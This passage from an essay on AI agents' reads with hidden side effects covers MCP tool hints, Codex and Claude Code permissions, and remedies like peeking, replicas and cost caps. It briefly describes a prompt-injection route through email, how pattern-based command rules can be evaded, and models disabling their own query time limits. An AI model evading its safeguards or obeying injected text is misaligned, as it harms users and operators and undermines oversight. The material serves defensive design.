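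Asking can be right even when looking has a slightly lower average cost. If the chance of the lock were 0.3 percent, the average cost would be 9.5 for the query and 10 for asking. But about three queries in every thousand would cause a loss of 1,500, and many owners would accept an extra half point each time to avoid that.

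## Designing tools and permissions for reads that have side effects

The harness, rather than the agent, usually determines whether the agent asks before reading. For a tool that somebody else wrote, the harness often relies on a label that the tool's author attached.

### Four hints and what they leave out

MCP, the standard for linking agents to tools, defines labels of this kind. Since March 2025, developers of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools, have been able to attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. If a developer leaves out a hint, the schema of the Model Context Protocol (2025) sets the value that the client, the part of a harness that connects to the server, should assume.

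| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool "does not modify its environment" | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

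The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume an unlabelled tool may destroy something. The first definition is weak because the schema doesn't say what counts as the environment. A tool that runs a BigQuery query modifies no data, so its author can truthfully mark it read-only even if a call costs $62.50. The same is true of a tool that sends KEYS to a busy Redis server, holds a PostgreSQL lock for ten minutes or sets off a security alert.

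The destructive and idempotent hints have meaning only when the read-only hint is false, so a tool marked read-only can't carry a warning that repeated calls do harm. A developer whose tool receives messages from an Amazon queue should mark it as not read-only, since each receipt raises the message's receive count. But no combination of the four hints can express that the first ten receipts only delay the message and the eleventh removes it from the queue.

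According to the schema, clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from a server they don't trust, because a tool's author can mark it read-only even if it deletes files. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol's blog, the compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The post adds that most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

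For reads, honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than deliberate mislabeling. A developer who marks a mail-opening tool read-only may never have considered that opening a message can mark it as read, and a trusted company can make that mistake as easily as a stranger.

### What a read-only label unlocks

In May 2026, version 0.134.0 of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, began running tools with a read-only hint at the same time, while other tools normally still ran one after another. Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* gives the example of three lookups that take half a second each and a write that takes a fifth of a second. Together they take 1.7 seconds in sequence, or about 0.7 if the lookups overlap.

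In July, Codex gained an approval setting called `writes`. According to *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), tools marked read-only run without approval, and all others, including unlabeled tools, need approval each time. A tool marked both read-only and destructive also needs approval, so a tool's author can't use the read-only label to override the destructive one.

A user who chooses this setting therefore lets the agent call any tool marked read-only without a prompt and in parallel. If the online shop's database tool has this label, an agent studying how orders vary by customer, region, month, product, hour and payment method can send six ten-minute queries at once. Vaughan warns that a read-only tool connected to an outside service with strict rate limits may fail when calls run in parallel, and notes that Codex doesn't slow down for tools marked as open-world.

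According to Vaughan, ChatGPT's developer mode also uses the hint, to show a READ or WRITE badge, and Copilot in the VS Code editor asks for confirmation when a tool lacks the read-only label. Tool authors therefore have a reason to apply the label generously, since their users then get fewer interruptions and faster results. No client offers a comparable benefit for disclosing that a read is expensive.

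### How coding agents approve their own reads

Most of a coding agent's reads are ordinary shell commands, which have no MCP labels, so the harness keeps its own list of read-only commands. Claude Code's list includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and read-only forms of `git`, and Anthropic says these commands run without a prompt in every permission mode. Users can't edit the list, but they can add a rule that requires approval for a particular command or blocks it.

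The exceptions show that Anthropic has considered the side effects of some reads. In Manual mode, the harness prompts the user before a command reads a network path on Windows, because opening such a path can send the user's Windows credentials to the machine it names. It also prompts before a command changes to another folder and runs git there, because git may execute scripts stored in that folder, and before `find` runs with the option that deletes what it finds. These are all risks to security or to the user's files. An ordinary `git status` runs without a prompt, although it can make a colleague's script or the user's own commit fail.

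In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in this mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the harness approves read-only actions before they reach the classifier, and omits file reads and searches from the classifier's input. The classifier's default rules also allow read-only web requests, and allow the agent to read a file of secrets and send each one to the service it belongs to. But they forbid some kinds of looking, such as scanning neighbouring machines that the agent didn't start.

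These harnesses should not ask about every read, because people soon stop reading the questions. Some automatic reads also protect people. Claude Code runs `git status` itself before a command that would discard uncommitted work, so that the classifier can take into account whether any exists, and this protection justifies the small risk of a lock.

Codex handles the lock differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its default sandbox, which limits what commands can do, keeps a project's `.git` folder read-only. `git status` should therefore be unable to create the lock file, and git skips that optional step and still reports the status. However, the agent needs approval to make a commit, since a commit writes to the same folder. The sandbox also blocks network access by default, which prevents the agent from affecting outside systems but also from reading them.

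Some of these controls are easier to get around than others. Claude Code's command rules compare the text of a command with a pattern, so a rule against `redis-cli KEYS` wouldn't stop a short Python program from sending KEYS. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the agent's own program checks these rules, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on a command and every program it starts. For Redis, the firmest control is on the server, where an administrator can block the agent's account from using KEYS and the other "dangerous" commands.

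### The argument over new hints

By March 2026, MCP's contributors had made five proposals for new annotations or closely related features, and that month's post announced a group to consider them together. For example, they would let tool authors mark tools that return secrets or unsafe output, or record how much a client should trust the data. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the most developed proposal after finding gaps in their own products.

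The proposals reflect a concern with data theft, and few people in this debate were thinking about unread marks or slow queries. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which describes an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker can trick such an agent into forwarding the private data by hiding an instruction in an email. The danger of a read depends on the other tools in the session, and a client can't tell from `search_emails` alone whether the combination is safe.

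Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer of the protocol, responded to one proposal by asking what a client would do differently with the new information. The post uses this question as a test, and the existing hints pass it. For instance, a client can skip confirmation for a read-only tool or retry an idempotent one after a failure.

Hints that can only be true or false are less useful for the side effects of reads. A `costsMoneyHint` would be true of every BigQuery query, whether it cost a hundredth of a cent or $62.50, so a client would have to ask the user about all of them or none. An estimated price would be more useful, since a client could run anything under a dollar and ask about the rest. But the estimate depends on the query, and a server publishes its hints before the agent writes the query.

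A file tool that can both read and delete has to be labeled destructive for every call. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes that the client send the server the tool's name and intended arguments before calling it, and that the server return labels for that particular call. The server could then label a request to read as read-only. The proposal mentions cost estimates and rate limits as possible later uses but leaves them out of scope.

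It would need one change to help with expensive reads. SamMorrowDrums explained that a client could skip the extra request if it wasn't going to ask the user anyway, and clients don't ask about tools marked read-only. The client would then approve the query without receiving its price. SamMorrowDrums also said that if servers began to return other useful information this way, clients should always ask for it. That would add a request to every read, so the server would have to answer within milliseconds.

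The March post, however, argues that a hint should only inform decisions. If a label is useful only when it is true, the post says, the guarantee should come from access rights, network controls or the software that runs the tool. This is convincing for effects that someone can prevent outright. A spending cap, for example, works even if the tool's author forgot to declare a price. But when an agent is choosing between two permitted reads, a cap can't help it avoid the one that clears unread marks, while a truthful label can.

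The group's founding document, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026), left open whether labels should change from call to call and whether results should carry labels too. The group can only make recommendations. The list of changes in the protocol's July 2026 revision includes no new tool annotation, so for now tool authors must find another way to declare that a tool charges money or takes a lock.

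### Remedies that work without the label

**Peeking.** The cleanest remedy is an operation that returns the same information without the side effect. IMAP has one for mail, and Microsoft's Azure Service Bus has one for queues, which shows a message without hiding it from the workers or adding to its delivery count. Peeking avoids changing the data and has almost no drawback for the reader, but only the service's designers can provide it, and Amazon's SQS has no equivalent. A peek still creates a log entry, adds load and counts against the rate limit.

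**Skipping optional locks.** Setting `GIT_OPTIONAL_LOCKS=0` in the harness keeps its git commands from blocking a commit, at the cost of some repeated work.

**Replicas and snapshots.** A replica is a second database server that continuously copies changes from the first. If the shop's agent sends its ten-minute query to a replica, the colleague's update doesn't have to wait, and the website stays up. The shop pays for another machine, and the replica lags behind the main server, often by less than a second, though the delay can grow to minutes when the main server is busy. An agent that corrects an order and then checks it on the replica may see the old value and make the correction again.

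Long queries also cause problems on a replica. The replica has to add the colleague's new column too, and the agent's query blocks that change. By default, PostgreSQL waits up to 30 seconds and then cancels the query. An administrator can raise the limit to fifteen minutes, but then the replica may fall fifteen minutes behind for everyone who reads from it. Another setting makes the main server keep the old row versions that the replica's queries still need. This prevents many cancellations but brings back the delayed cleaning that the replica was meant to avoid.

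Reading from a snapshot, such as a nightly copy, removes these conflicts altogether. At four in the afternoon, a copy made at two in the morning is fourteen hours old, which is recent enough to find the shop's best customers but too old to show why an order is stuck. Each copy also contains the customers' personal details, so somebody has to protect it.

**Time limits.** A limit on each query shortens a lock but may not prevent an outage. In the shop's case, the free connections ran out about five seconds after the colleague's update began to wait. A 30-second limit on the agent's queries would shorten the outage from eight minutes to less than half a minute. Preventing it would require a limit under five seconds, which is too short for many useful queries. The colleague could also set the update to give up after waiting two seconds for its lock and try again later. That would protect the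 website from long queries written by people as well as by the agent.

PostgreSQL lets a session change its own statement time limit, so an agent that writes SQL can turn the limit off with one command. Models do this because a query failed. Enforcing the limit requires either a separate program that ends the agent's long queries or a tool that accepts only a single SELECT statement.

The current draft of the Model Context Protocol makes a related mistake easier: leaving a database transaction open while the model generates its next call. The protocol no longer keeps a session between calls, so the draft advises a server that needs to keep something open, such as a transaction, to give the model an identifier for it and accept that identifier in later calls. The draft also recommends stating in the tool's description how long such an item lasts. For a transaction on a busy table, a few seconds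 would be sensible.

**Dry runs.** BigQuery can check a query and report how much data it would process, without running it or charging for it. The agent that was about to spend $62.50 on ten rows would see that its query would process 10 tebibytes, and could ask for one column instead. The estimate takes an extra request, and for clustered tables it can be too high. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command is a rougher equivalent. It estimates the work in arbitrary units, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the database's statistics are out of date. An agent also has to avoid EXPLAIN ANALYZE, which runs the query to measure it. Neither estimate includes the risk of a lock.

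BigQuery customers can cap the data a query reads, and a query that would exceed the cap fails without charge. On the 10-tebibyte table, a cap of half a tebibyte would allow the one-column query at $1.25 and refuse the full scan. But forty queries just under the cap would still cost nearly $125, so the owner also needs a daily quota. A quota of two tebibytes would limit the agent's spending to $12.50 a day. A cap sometimes refuses a query the owner would have paid for. This happens more often on clustered tables, where BigQuery compares the cap with its high estimate.

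An agent needs its own account to have its own daily limit. The audit log then distinguishes the nurse's reads from the agent's, and a security team can disable the agent without locking out the nurse. On GitHub, an app that acts as itself has its own request allowance, so an agent that runs out partway through 600 repositories doesn't affect the programmer's release script. The service has to handle the extra load, because it now serves two allowances instead of one.

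The main risk is that the new account can see too much. If a hospital gives one account to an agent that serves every ward, a nurse could ask it about patients whose charts the nurse isn't allowed to open. The agent should be able to read only what both its own account and the person asking are allowed to see, which is another reason for credentials that name both. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) takes a smaller step by asking clients to identify themselves with every request. Clients supply this information themselves, so an operator can use it to help count requests but not to control access.

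**Caching.** The July revision also requires servers to state how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat certain results as fresh, and whether a shared cache may keep them. If a result is good for a minute and the agent checks it every ten seconds, only one read in six reaches the server. This can reduce load and fees and avoid waking a suspended database, but the agent's information may be a minute old and the service's log omits the other five reads. The requirement covers lists and the documents that MCP calls resources, but not the results of tool calls, such as a database query sent through a tool. Codex applies the same idea to the web by default, searching an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says it does this to reduce the agent's exposure to hostile text, but it should also reduce traffic to the websites.

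### Databases that answer with prices and advice

These remedies work around systems designed for people and fixed programs. Liu and colleagues instead propose a database designed for agents. An agent would send its queries with a brief, a few sentences on what it is trying to find out, whether it is still exploring and how exact the answer has to be. The database would use the brief to decide which queries to run, in what order and how precisely, and could give exploratory queries lower priority than other work.

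The database would also give the agent advice. Before running an expensive query, it could send the agent a cost estimate and suggest a narrower version. If a query returned nothing because the agent had searched for "CA" in a column that spells out "California", the database could point this out and save the agent several more queries. Language models inside the database, which the researchers call sleeper agents, would prepare this advice while the query ran.

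In the shop's case, the agent would send its query about frequent buyers with a note that rough figures will do. The database would return an estimate of ten minutes for the full query, a warning that the website is using the same table, and an option to get an answer from one percent of customers in a few seconds. The agent could accept that option or explain why it needs the full count.

The proposal includes a shared store of what earlier agents learned, such as which table holds sales and how it records dates, so that later agents needn't relearn it. Liu and colleagues warn that if someone adds a sales table, agents relying on the store may keep using the old ones and give wrong answers. They also note that agents acting for different people may ask similar questions, and sharing the answers could reveal something that one of those people has no right to know.

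Most of this is a plan. The advice has the best evidence, since hints in the prompt reduced the number of queries in the paper's own experiment. But people who knew the data wrote those hints, and a sleeper agent's advice may be worse. Running more models also costs money, and the database would have to rely on briefs that the agents write. An agent that describes every query as urgent would get ahead of an honest one, unless the operator also limits what each account can use.

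Liu and colleagues also want database branches that take few resources to create. A branch is a disposable copy of a database that shares its unchanged data. They observed that on Neon, a PostgreSQL service with branches, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid changes 50 times as often. An agent can use a branch for an observation that might change something, such as running a test suite that deletes its own data, and discard the branch after looking at the result.

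### A mailbox tool with three ways to look

Someone who builds a mail tool can apply much of this at once. The tenant's assistant cleared forty unread marks because it had only one way to get information out of a message. The version below replaces it with three tools for an IMAP server.

| Tool | What it returns | How the server gets it | `readOnlyHint` | Effect on the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
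| `search_messages` | Sender, subject, date and a short snippet | Searches and peeks with the mailbox opened by EXAMINE | True | None |
| `peek_message` | The full text of one message | Peeks with the mailbox opened by EXAMINE | True | None |
| `open_and_mark_read` | The full text of one message | Fetches normally with the mailbox opened by SELECT | False | Marks the message as read on all the owner's devices |

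A single tool with an optional `mark_read` setting would need less code, but its label would have to describe the worst case, so a client that requests approval for writes would also request it for every peek. Separate tools let the harness approve the first two automatically and request approval for the third, and they let a user forbid the third. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a tool by name removes it from the model's list of tools, so the model can't choose it by mistake.

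The first two tools use EXAMINE, so an error in their code can't clear the marks. None of the three should load images or send read receipts, so that reading a message doesn't alert its sender.

`open_and_mark_read` is idempotent, because opening the same message again has no further effect. It is better to leave `destructiveHint` at its default of true, because the tenant loses an entry from a to-do list, although the schema doesn't count a tool as destructive if it only adds things, and this one technically only adds a flag. Codex would ask about this tool in its `writes` setting whichever value is used.

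MCP has no dedicated hints for prices, log entries or read marks, but it lets authors add extra fields to a tool under a name they control. The mail tool could have a field called `com.example/effects` that lists whether a call marks messages as read, notifies the sender, adds a log entry or uses up part of a request allowance. A harness from the same company could act on this. Other clients will ignore a field they don't recognise, so the author should put the same facts in the tool's description, which the model normally reads: "Returns the full text. Leaves the message unread."

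With these tools, the assistant searches for "rent", "lease" and "landlord" and gets six matches. It peeks at two of them, finds the landlord's letter and answers, and all forty messages stay unread. The model also receives much less text. If every message is 1,000 tokens and every snippet is 50, the harness sends the model 3,900 tokens of results over the three steps. Opening all forty messages one at a time would have sent 820,000, because the harness resends earlier results at each step.

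Searching can miss a relevant message that opening everything would have caught. If the landlord wrote about the boiler without using any of the three words, the assistant would wrongly answer no. The search tool should therefore also report how many unread messages did not match. If there are 34, the assistant can peek at them, which uses more tokens but still changes nothing for the tenant.

### Who should be responsible

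A tool maker is usually the only person who knows that a read has a hidden effect. The tenant can't see the difference between two ways of fetching a message, and neither can the model unless somebody describes it. Correcting the tool also protects everyone who uses it, whichever agent they have. The HTTP standard likewise makes the site's owner responsible for delete links. But a tool maker doesn't know what the unread marks mean to the tenant, or that a colleague plans an update at two minutes past nine. It also gains little from labelling its own product as expensive.

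The argument for relying on the operator, the organisation whose system the agent reads, is that it can enforce time limits, quotas and access rights on all agents, careful or not. MCP's draft rules require servers to limit the rate of tool calls and control access. DAPLab, a data systems laboratory at Columbia University, goes further and argues that the environment in which agents work should absorb the risk before they act. It reasons that nobody can hold an agent accountable, while users can blame the agent.

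DAPLab focuses on agents that write. It describes a read-only agent's errors as wrong answers, which leaves out the outage, the bill and the lost to-do list. Its argument about accountability applies to those harms too. The argument's weak point is that an operator can see a query but not the reason for it, so any limits restrict essential reads as well as needless ones. The operator may also have had no say in whether agents read its system. GNOME didn't invite the crawlers, and now everyone who visits its site has to wait for a puzzle to be solved.

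Only the agent's side knows why it wants to look and whether it already has the answer. The agent can peek, stop after finding the letter, or ask the shop's owner before running a ten-minute query. Under MCP's draft, clients should set timeouts, log tool calls and ask the user about sensitive operations. But a model can miss an effect that nobody has told it about, and an instruction to be careful can drop out of a long conversation. In practice, the company that builds the harness and the person who starts the agent have to be responsible for these precautions, since a model can't pay for the damage.

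The fairest way to divide responsibility is by who can prevent each kind of harm. Tool makers should answer for changes hidden inside a read, because nobody else can easily find them. Operators should answer for limits on load and spending on their own systems, because no single client can track what all the others are doing. Whoever builds or runs an agent should answer for reads the agent didn't need and warnings it ignored. In the shop's outage, most of the responsibility falls on the shop, because it let a ten-minute query run on its live database with no limit. If the database tool had returned an estimate of ten minutes and the agent had run the query anyway, the company that built the agent would bear the larger share.
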